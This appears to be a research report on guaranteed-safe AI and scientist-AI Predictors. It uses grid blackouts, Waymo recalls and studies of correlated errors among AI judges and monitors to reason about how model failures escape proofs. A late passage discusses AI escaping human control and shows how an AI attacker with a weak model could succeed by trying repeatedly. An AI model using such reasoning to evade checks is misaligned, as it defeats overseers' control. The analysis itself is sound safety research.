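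Another assumption is that the data will eventually reveal everything that observation can reveal about how the world works. Even then, if two theories of people's motives predict the same observable behaviour, the data can't show which is right, and only the prior can make one more probable than the other.

Bengio and colleagues also assume that theories about hidden facts will explain what people say better than theories about talk alone, because beliefs are usually caused by the state of the world. That is reasonable for reports of a measles outbreak, but less so for a rumour that the vaccine is dangerous, which can spread from parent to parent without any fact behind it. Finally, the word "intends" has to keep its ordinary meaning inside the Predictor, and they think testers should check by experiment that it does.

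### Predicting choices in the laboratory

Nobody has yet built a Predictor that could test these assumptions, so the closest evidence comes from language models. The most ambitious attempt to predict individual choices is *Centaur*. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by further training Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on data from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They then tested it on choices it had not seen, in increasingly unfamiliar settings.

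The table gives the typical probability each model assigned to the choice a person actually made, converted from the published scores. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the useful comparison is between models within a row.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' models for the specific task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
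| Familiar kind of game with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of the training | 19% | 15% | Not tested |

Centaur did best in every row, including the unfamiliar ones, but critics have questioned how. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can guess the next one fairly well from the previous ones without understanding the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to choose option J every time. A model that followed this order would have predicted people's real choices badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. It did worse than with the original instructions, so it was not ignoring the instructions completely. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological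 Tasks*, Xie and Zhu also attribute much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in people's past choices. When they removed those choices, Centaur did worse than the psychologists' models on some tasks.

The ministry needs a harder kind of prediction, because nobody has made choices under its new policy yet. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested this kind of prediction by having Centaur play whole games on its own instead of predicting a player's next move. In one game, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. A program that always repeats the player's last choice would predict most moves correctly, but it would never switch options when playing on its own. Centaur predicted moves well in this game, but in some of its own runs it never adapted to the change.

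In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left. Centaur failed to reproduce this, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration on the same task. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur did worse than a model built for the task, both at predicting people's moves and at playing like them.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argue that matching what people do doesn't show that a model reproduces how they decide. This criticism matters for scientist AI, because its forecasts for new policies depend on finding the right causes, but it might not matter for a set-valued model, which only has to include whatever people do.

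### Simulated people and real trials

Some researchers build a "digital twin" of a person by giving a language model her answers to a long questionnaire and asking it how she would answer new questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin a real person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, on both the twins and the people.

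| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, for comparison | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 1 would mean that every answer matched exactly. Using the hundreds of extra answers hardly improved accuracy compared with using just 14 facts, such as age, sex and income. The twins were not much better at estimating group averages, for which they were about as informative as asking ten real people.

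Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much better results with twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey. Their best version reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59. But they tested it on questions held back from the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues ran new studies. The two teams may also have calculated their correlations differently. Peng and colleagues point out that comparing people on each question is a harder test than comparing questions for each person.

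For a policy, predicting an intervention's average effect on people's behaviour is more useful. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. This also held for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, likewise found that models could reproduce the direction of several effects but did not consistently match their size.

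A simulation can predict people's individual answers fairly realistically and still misjudge how a message affects them. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used LLMs to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in a test of 11 climate messages. On a 100-point scale, the models' errors on individual answers averaged 24 to 26 points, close to the 23 to 24 points of ordinary regression. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regression's. When Li and Ji showed the models examples from similar people, the predictions of individual answers improved, but most estimates of the effects got worse. One model's error in estimating the effect on actions rose from 8 points to 44.

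The errors were largest for actions. Li and Ji attribute this partly to the models' failure to capture how a particular message leads people to act, and partly to the models linking actions too closely to opinions. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was only 0.11. In one model's simulations it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when Li and Ji asked the model to reason with a psychological theory. A Predictor that linked opinions and actions as closely would overestimate how many of the parents who said yes would turn up at the clinic.

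Li and Ji used small, older models, and newer ones do better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (November 2026), Vivalt gave several models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. If half of all parents attend a clinic, an error of 0.053 standard deviations in predicting attendance is less than 3 percentage points.

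The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges did so about that often. They were wider for effects that were harder to predict. AI has also overtaken people at forecasting geopolitical events, according to research by the Forecasting Research Institute that Vivalt cites.

This is good evidence for using AI to predict average responses to ordinary policies, but weaker evidence that AI can predict harm. Few of the trials had bad results, so they are a poor test of whether a model would recognise a policy that kills people. A set that has to contain the true result 99.9% of the time would also be hard to check. Even a correct set would miss only once or twice in the 1,459 questions that Vivalt used across all the models, too few times to measure the rate properly.

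Larger models will probably improve some predictions more than others. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) compared 85 small models trained with different amounts of computing power, along with 35 larger ones. Most simulations of opinions and behaviour improved with scale, especially for populations well represented in English text on the web. Scale did not help the models match people's aversion to risk. Parents in remote villages who are deciding whether to risk a vaccine are a hard case because they write little on the English-language web and their choice depends partly on their aversion to risk.

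### Forecasts that change what people do

Predicting how people respond is harder still when the forecast itself affects them. Suppose a grid operator correctly estimates a 40% chance of an electricity shortage tomorrow evening and publishes that figure. Households read it and put off using their washing machines, so the chance falls and the published figure is now too high.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues ask for a forecast that stays correct after people have reacted to it. If q is the published probability, the condition is:

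q = probability of a shortage, given that the operator publishes q

A forecast that remains correct after publication is a fixed point. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 40% without a published forecast, and each percentage point in the forecast lowers that chance by half a point. Publishing 40% would lower the chance to 20%, and publishing 20% would lower it only to 30%. The fixed point solves q = 0.4 − 0.5q, which gives about 27%.

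More than one forecast can be correct once published. Suppose pharmacies stockpile a medicine whenever the published chance of a shortage is 50% or more, and the actual chance is 80% if they stockpile and 10% if they don't. Forecasts of 10% and 80% would both be correct once published, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them, but publishing 80% would make a shortage likely. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the software around the Predictor, which has to follow explicit rules that people have audited, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm, which here is 10%.

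There may also be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that is still correct once published. Suppose a reserve power station starts up only if the published chance of a shortage is at least 30%, and that starting it cuts the chance from 40% to 10%. Any forecast below 30% leaves the station off and the chance at 40%, while any forecast of 30% or more brings the chance down to 10%.

For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the figure that comes closest to being correct. Here that figure is just under 30%, which is wrong by about 10 points and leaves the station off. A forecast of exactly 30% would be wrong by 20 points but would cut the chance of a shortage to 10%. The guardrail wouldn't necessarily block the lower figure, because publishing it is no riskier than publishing nothing. People would have to decide in advance whether accuracy or preventing a shortage comes first.

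This can happen only if the response jumps at some threshold, because at least one fixed point always exists when the chance of a shortage changes smoothly with the forecast. The operator can also avoid the problem by publishing two figures, 40% with the reserve station off and 10% with it on. That works when a few known people can respond in a few known ways, but not when millions of households each respond differently.

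Finding a fixed point also requires knowing how people will react, and their reactions can change. After several warnings with no shortage, households may stop paying attention. With a set-valued model, the proof wouldn't depend on how people react, because it would require the grid to have enough reserve whether everyone responds to the warning or nobody does. The operator would have to pay for power stations it seldom uses.

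### People as disturbances, adversaries and judges

The usefulness of each approach also depends on how people affect the system. Most people affect it without trying to, like the owners of a million electric cars who plug in when they get home. A model of the grid can treat them as a disturbance, and a set-valued model works well if something physical limits what they can do. If each charger draws at most 7 kilowatts, a million cars can't draw more than 7 gigawatts, whatever their owners decide. The earlier assumption that demand would stay below 2 gigawatts relied on people's habits, and a Predictor could estimate how often it would fail. The operator could then use the Predictor's forecast to plan for normal evenings and the 7-gigawatt limit in the proof. If the operator can't afford enough reserve for 7 gigawatts, it has to limit the chargers or accept a guarantee that depends on people's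 habits.

Adversaries look for whatever the designers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing inadequate against them, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. A proof that covers a set of behaviours holds regardless of anyone's motives, so it protects against an attacker as well as against a careless user, as long as the set includes everything the attacker can do. For example, a supplier of synthetic DNA could prove that its software refuses every order containing a listed sequence, but that proof would not cover a customer who splits the sequence between two suppliers.

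Scientist AI might notice a suspicious customer who isn't on any list, but it has trouble with a careful one. Suppose one customer in a million wants to make a pathogen. If he places the same order as an honest researcher and gives the same explanation, the evidence doesn't distinguish them, and the correct probability that he is dangerous stays at one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect the design to be partly protected against people who plant false claims in its training data, because the Predictor would weigh each claim against other explanations. This helps less when people lie about their own intentions, because there are few other records to compare the claim with.

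People also have to judge what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague term with borderline cases that people disagree about. They suggest that a specification could refer to how a group of wise people would judge an outcome, and that society should ideally settle acceptable levels of risk through collective deliberation. A verifier can check whether a system stays within a limit people have agreed on, but it can't determine what that limit should be.

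A Predictor could estimate how a panel of judges would rule on thousands of cases that no real panel has time to hear. But Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins relied on stereotypes, had ideological biases, represented some groups worse than others and were more rational than real people. If a simulated panel had the same faults, a specification based on its rulings would have them too, and a proof that a system meets that specification would still be valid.

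Even a perfect simulation of the judges would show only what they would say. Bengio and colleagues treat a contested moral statement as a record of someone's view, and they don't promise that the Predictor will converge on moral truth. It might correctly forecast that 70% of a panel would object to withdrawing the mobile vaccination teams, but that wouldn't establish whether the objectors are right. The forecast is at least easier to check than a parent's intention, because the ministry can ask a real panel about a random sample of the cases and compare the answers.

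## What happens when the world leaves the model

A proof that a controller is safe covers only the events that its world model allows. A model failure is an event outside that set. It can happen because a disturbance exceeds the limit that engineers set for it, or because the model leaves out a variable that matters. The 2019 power cut in Britain is an example of the first, and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal is an example of the second. Neither grid relied on a formal certificate, but the official investigations give enough detail to work out what a frequency certificate would have covered.

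### Britain, 9 August 2019

On a Friday afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line in England. This is common, and the line's protection cleared the fault within a tenth of a second. But generators then began to drop off the grid. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), the energy regulator's investigation, traces the losses:

| When | Supply lost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Within about a second | 737 MW from the Hornsea 1 wind farm, 244 MW from a steam turbine at Little Barford power station, about 150 MW from small local generators | About 1,130 MW |
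| As the frequency fell quickly | 350 to 430 MW from more small generators | About 1,500 MW |
| Over the next minute or so | 210 MW from a gas turbine at Little Barford, about 200 MW from small generators, and a further change equal to about 100 MW that nobody could trace | At least 1,990 MW |

The operator, National Grid ESO, held reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW. The frequency fell to 49.1 hertz, recovered slightly, and then dropped below 48.8 hertz as the later losses occurred. At that point automatic relays disconnected 1.15 million customers. The frequency returned to 50 hertz within five minutes of the lightning strike.

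A frequency certificate with a limit of 1,000 MW would have covered the first two large failures, because the combined output of the wind farm and the steam turbine was 981 MW. It would have done so even though the rules didn't require the operator to plan for losing both together. Losing the small generators as well took the total past 1,000 MW.

Many of them disconnected because the frequency was falling. They had devices that switch a generator off when the frequency changes by more than 0.125 hertz per second, since a rapid change can mean that the generator has lost its connection to the main grid. The certificate for the invented 10-gigawatt grid treated the lost supply as an external event. If a falling frequency can cause further losses, the limit has to include them. If 200 MW of small generators on that grid had the same devices, losing a 500 MW power station would disconnect them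 too, and the batteries would have to cover 700 MW. Alternatively, the operator could keep every possible loss below 250 MW, which is too small to trigger the devices. National Grid ESO had taken a similar precaution that day by limiting the largest group of generators to 969 MW.

The certificate would also have depended on the reserves working as promised. On the day, the providers that had to respond within ten seconds delivered 17% less than they should have. Ofgem doubts that full delivery would have prevented the power cut. Still, a certificate based on full delivery could have been wrong even for losses below 1,000 MW.

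The last layer of backup worked, though it reduced the load less than expected. The relays disconnected 892 MW of demand, but the transmission grid's load fell by only about 350 MW. Roughly 550 MW of small generation had apparently gone offline at the same moment, and Ofgem called for more work to find out why.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the Iberian blackout as Europe's first blackout from overvoltage. Grid voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power.

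In the half hour before the blackout, power flows had twice begun to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations, partly by reducing exports to France, but this left lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage. The voltage was still within its limits at 12:32. Then, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large wind and solar farms reduced their output by about 500 MW. Under the Spanish rules of the time, these plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to what they generated, so they absorbed less and the voltage rose again.

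At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 1,655 MW disconnected over the next 21 seconds. Each disconnection removed more of the reactive power absorption that had been holding the voltage down. At 12:33:19 the Iberian grid began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and soon more than 50 million people had no electricity.

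Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations showed the grid could survive the loss of any single component. A frequency certificate could also have been correct that morning, but it would have given no guarantee about disconnections triggered by voltage, because its only variables are frequency and battery power. Its monitor would have had little to react to until generators were already dropping out, and the grid fell out of step 22 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected.

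The usual backup, automatically disconnecting customers, was also the wrong one. It worked as designed and helps when supply is short, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with Europe, so strengthening the frequency certificate in that way would not have saved the grid.

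Engineers could have included voltage in the model because its physics is well understood. The simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. But a voltage certificate would have depended on accurate assumptions about the generators. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, said its daily calculations assumed every generator followed the voltage rules. The operator had an interest in blaming the generators, but the panel also found that several large conventional plants met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time. Some plants had protection that disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Even if every generator had complied, the safety margin would have been small, because Spain let the 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440.

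Power Magazine reports that the panel found remarkably similar causes behind an earlier incident in south-eastern Europe in 2024, so somebody looking for missing variables could have found this one.

### How long a proof lasts

Dalrymple and colleagues' formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, applied earlier to pedestrians, also shows how long a controller's proof can be relied on. Here ε is the highest chance that the model is wrong at any one step, and n is the number of steps. An ε of one in a million sounds reassuring. For a controller that takes one step a second, it gives:

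| Period | Steps | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 86,400 | 92% |
| One week | 604,800 | 55% |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 7% |
| One year | 31,536,000 | 0.000000000002% |

This is a lower limit, and the real chance may be much higher. A grid can leave its model without anything bad happening. Errors also tend to come in clusters, since a model that is wrong at 12:33:16 is probably still wrong a second later. If the model is wrong for one second in a million on average, and each failure lasts 100 seconds, a new failure begins about once every three years. The chance of getting through a year without one is then about 73%.

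To guarantee 99% over a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion. To be 95% confident of a rate that low from observation alone, an operator would need about 300 years without a model failure on an unchanged grid. In practice, ε therefore comes from judgement about how complete the model is. Before April 2025, an engineer with a frequency model and no record of overvoltage blackouts might have chosen a very small ε.

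### When every theory is wrong

A posterior can fail in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, and they regard Bayesian learning as the solution in theory. But Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the theories it is given. If none of them is true, the posterior normally concentrates on the one that fits the data best overall, which may still be badly wrong about a rare harm.

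Suppose a grid has two large power stations, and the harm is that both fail on the same day. The list contains two theories. In one, each station fails on 1% of days, and in the other on 2%. Both theories treat the failures as independent. In reality, each station does fail on 1% of days, but about one day in 1,000 a storm takes out both. The table compares typical data for 1,000 days with what each theory predicts:

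| | Neither fails | One fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | 981 days | 18 days | 1 day |
| 1% theory | 980.1 | 19.8 | 0.1 |
| 2% theory | 960.4 | 39.2 | 0.4 |

The day when both stations fail is four times as likely under the 2% theory, but the other 999 days favour the 1% theory by about 2,000 to 1. If the two theories started out equally probable, the 1% theory ends up about 500 times as probable as the 2% theory. Under the 1% theory, harm is expected on one day in 10,000, but the true rate is ten times that.

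More data of the same kind make this worse. After 2,000 days the odds are about 260,000 to 1, and the estimate of harm hasn't changed. The cautious rules from the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues don't help either, because they work only if the true theory is on the list. Even if the guardrail keeps both theories and uses the more pessimistic one, its bound is one day in 2,500, which is still below the true rate.

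An engineer could look for signs that every theory is wrong, for instance by comparing the number of double failures with the number predicted, but this takes a long time. Under the 1% theory, one double failure in 1,000 days has a probability of about 10%, so it would hardly count as a warning. After 27 years, there would be an obvious mismatch, with about ten double failures where the theory predicts one.

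Adding a theory about storms would fix the underlying problem, and a Predictor that can express a huge range of theories is more likely to include one. But the Predictor might still learn slowly. If the true theory starts with a thousandth of the 1% theory's prior probability, it would typically take about 13 years of data to become the more probable of the two.

### Operating domains and monitors

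Engineers limit the risk of model failure by declaring an operating domain, a list of the conditions in which they expect the model to hold. For a driverless car, it might specify certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. A monitor checks whether the system is still inside the domain, and a fallback takes over if it isn't. For proofs based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification require the system to stay within the conditions in which the theory is accurate.

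If a monitor catches 999 of every 1,000 model failures early enough for the fallback to work, the effective ε in the earlier calculation drops from one in a million to one in a billion. The guaranteed probability of staying safe for a year then rises from almost nothing to about 97%.

It is hard to recognise the edge of the domain, as Waymo's driverless taxis showed in 2026. The company offered rides on freeways, so its operating domain included open freeways but should have excluded stretches closed for construction. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones* (2026) reported a recall in June, after at least 13 incidents in which cars entered closed work zones. Waymo changed its software, but cars drove into work zones again. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) describes three that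 entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Later that month the company announced two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they involved 4,488 cars and concerned closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

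A car can't tell from its position on a map that a lane closed an hour ago. It has to recognise cones, signs and a police officer's gestures, which takes the same kind of machine learning as the driving. If the software that steers the car misreads a row of cones, a monitor that uses the same software will probably misread it too. California's ban replaced this boundary with a much cruder one. A car can reliably check whether it is on a freeway, but the ban also keeps it off all the freeways that are open. These events are evidence about operating domains in general, since Waymo's cars didn't have the kind of certificate that guaranteed-safe AI would require.

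In the two power cuts, monitors caused a different problem, because their fallbacks made the disturbance worse. The devices on Britain's small generators were monitors, and for many generators the shutdown they triggered was unnecessary. Switching off one small generator is harmless, but when hundreds of megawatts switch off together, the frequency falls faster and more devices react. Overvoltage protection in Spain caused a similar feedback loop with voltage. A world model therefore has to include the monitors and fallbacks themselves, with the settings that owners and manufacturers have actually chosen. Ofgem suspected that manufacturers had built some settings into British generators without the owners or network operators knowing.

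Thresholds can also be too slow. The European scale for grading grid incidents counts a high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reports that the Spanish voltage was more than 10% above its reference value for only 16 seconds. A monitor using that rule would have recorded no voltage violation in Spain before the blackout.

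### The dispute over guarantees in the open world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson raised a broader objection based on problems like these, arguing that formal verification would not produce strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He wrote that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any link to the physical world is an approximation. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked its software for internal bugs, but nobody proved that it would land safely. One analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

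The threats that worry people most are also the hardest to model. Dickson argued that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The measurements needed to start a whole-body simulation are also missing. Mapping a millionth of one human brain had produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not to transform modelling until it was superhuman, by which point it would be too late.

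Even a correct proof applies only if it describes the actual machine. Someone with a proof about a DNA synthesiser would still need to inspect the device on the bench for defects and hidden changes. The British power cut supports this point. National Grid ESO relied heavily on Hornsea 1's own statements that it complied with the technical rules, which require a wind farm to stay connected after a fault like the one on 9 August. The owner and the manufacturer had already found problems with voltage control at full capacity in their modelling, but nobody had discussed these with National Grid ESO. A software update was due four days after the lightning strike.

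Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, replied in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that he had more modest proofs in mind. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a body that approves safe ones, rather than work out for itself whether the sequence is dangerous. The proof would then concern cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware, which is a much more bounded problem, though people would still have to decide which sequences to approve.

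Omohundro also noted that engineers know the conditions in which their rules for designing bridges work, and that millions of bridges stand for decades. A critic answered that the rules work because the engineers want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro cited the ship that lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024 as an example of the kind of failure that better designs should guard against. Another participant replied that on a circuit diagram the power source never fails, so a proof based on the diagram would have missed the cause. Omohundro accepted that nobody can prevent every physical failure, and said the aim was to bound the probability of failure and limit the damage.

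Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. This works well for uncertainty about a quantity in the model, such as the energy stored in generators. If a variable is missing from the model, the engineer can only choose an ε, and any mistake in that choice carries through the formula.

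They also argue that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helped in the British case, where the operator had written down 1,000 MW, so investigators could compare it with the actual loss and ask whether the standard should change. But a frequency model doesn't list the assumption that voltage will not matter, so readers have to notice the omission. Methods also differ in how much they assume, and a relay that only needs to measure frequency relies on fewer assumptions than a proof about the whole grid.

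Their remaining reply concerns AI systems that escape human control. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI reliably carries out complicated plans. They argue that if an AI can do that, the world must be predictable enough for people to build sufficiently accurate models of it.

This is partly right, because a plan that depends on a long chain of correct predictions would fail in a world nobody could predict. But the AI needs to predict only the events its own plan depends on, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every action the AI might take. Someone who wanted to black out Spain would have needed to know that high voltage disconnects generators, but an engineer who wanted to prove a blackout impossible would have had to rule out every other cause as well.

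An attacker can also manage with a much less accurate model. Suppose an AI's plan works 20% of the time and the AI can try five times without anyone stopping it. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A model that is right 20% of the time is therefore enough for that attacker, even though it would be useless for a safety proof. An AI could also do serious harm by accident, with a poor model of the world and no plan.

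Finally, a good model inside an AI doesn't give people one they can use. If it consists of billions of numbers in a neural network, it is at best level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models, a black box that nobody can audit. People would have to extract it from the system they are trying to check, or build another of similar quality before that system became dangerous.

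## Whether joining the two cancels errors or adds to them

To bound the probability of failure, as Omohundro proposes, an engineer needs to know how likely the system is to cause harm if its world model is accurate and how likely that model is to be wrong. A proof gives only the first probability. A Predictor might lower the second, but it might also introduce its own errors.

### The risk inequality

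Take a controller over one year. Its world model either holds all year or fails at some point, so:

P(harm) = P(harm and the model holds) + P(harm and the model fails)

The first part is at most the verified risk, which is the limit that the verifier has proved on the assumption that the model holds. The second part is at most the probability that the model fails at all. Therefore:

P(harm) ≤ verified risk + P(model failure)

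Suppose the verified risk is 10⁻⁹ and the probability of model failure is 10⁻³, for a total of 0.001000001. (These figures, and any below without a named source, are illustrative.) If a team spends years on a stronger proof that lowers the verified risk to 10⁻¹², the total falls to 0.001000000001, an improvement of about one part in a million. Halving the probability of model failure would halve the total.

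The second term may overstate the danger, because a model can fail without harming anyone. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) addresses this problem in scientific arguments about catastrophes, such as the safety reports on particle colliders, by multiplying the chance that an argument is flawed by the chance of disaster if it is. If both chances were 10⁻³ here, the total risk would be about 10⁻⁶, still a thousand times the verified risk. A verifier can't supply the chance of disaster if the model is wrong, because that depends on events outside the model.

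A flaw rate of 10⁻³ isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also distinguish flaws in the underlying theory, in the model that researchers derive from it, and in the calculations. A computer-checked proof removes nearly all the calculation errors. If the chance of a flaw is 0.01% in the theory, 0.1% in the model and 0.1% in the calculations, checking the proof lowers the total from about 0.21% to 0.11%, and more proof checking can't lower it further.

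### What a Predictor could take off the second term

Before a controller goes into service, a Predictor could identify hazards that the model leaves out. Given a frequency model of the Spanish grid, for example, it might have flagged that voltage was missing. A Predictor could also widen the limits on disturbances already in the model. In Britain, it might have predicted that small generators would disconnect when the frequency fell quickly. Engineers would then change the model and repeat the proof.

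These uses are fairly safe if the Predictor can only add hazards and raise limits. If it adds a hazard that doesn't exist, the operator pays for unneeded reserves, and if it misses a real one, the model is no worse than before. A Predictor that can also delete hazards or lower limits could make the model less safe, so people should have to approve those changes.

Once the controller is running, the Predictor could look for signs that the model has failed and trigger the fallback. Unlike a monitor with fixed thresholds, it could use weather reports or maintenance records. The inequality becomes:

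P(harm) ≤ verified risk + P(model failure) × (share missed + share caught × P(fallback fails))

If the Predictor catches 90% of model failures in time and the fallback always works, the second term falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. If the fallback fails one time in 20, the term is 1.45 × 10⁻⁴.

If the same Predictor also wrote the world model, it presumably included every hazard it could identify, so most of the remaining failures come from hazards it can't identify. It might then catch only 20% of those failures, which leaves the second term at 8 × 10⁻⁴.

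That isn't always a reason to have people write the model. If the Predictor's model failed only an eighth as often as the engineers', catching 20% of its failures would also give 10⁻⁴. It might be better to have one AI system write the model and another look for failures, provided they don't have the same blind spots.

False alarms reduce the benefit of combining the two. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) notes that a second safety system makes missed emergencies rarer but may cause more unnecessary shutdowns. Suppose the Predictor raises a false alarm every 100 days, and switching to the fallback causes harm one time in 10,000. False alarms then add about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ expected harms a year, which cancels about 40% of the benefit of catching 90% of model failures.

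### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n times, they fail together at most once in n² times, as long as their failures are independent. Their examples include a group of different AI models that screen for malicious inputs.

It is hard to make two systems fail independently. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each system independently fails in 10% of the hard ones and never in the others. Each system fails once in 1,000 situations. They fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate given by multiplying their failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby describe this effect in software. When one version fails, the situation is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

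Different AI models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

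The problem persists in recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, if two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, the second catches about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. If overlooked hazards followed the same pattern, a second leading model would lower the 10⁻³ only to about 6 × 10⁻⁴.

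A weaker model may be a better checker. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, but by the same arithmetic, one of them would still catch about 55% of a leading model's errors. It would also reject about a third of the leading model's correct answers, so people would have to sort through many false alarms.

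Choosing a checker from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family shared no fewer errors. Pairing a model that hesitated to give verdicts with a decisive one helped more. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude model and a Gemini model over 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. An operator would therefore have to measure the overlap in errors on its own kind of problem.

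Measuring how errors correlate between pairs of models isn't enough, because it can understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it is probably at least 3%.

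A Predictor's main task would be closer to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may differ. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the correlation was 0.59 for rough numerical estimates, so averaging 30 different models reduced error about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones.

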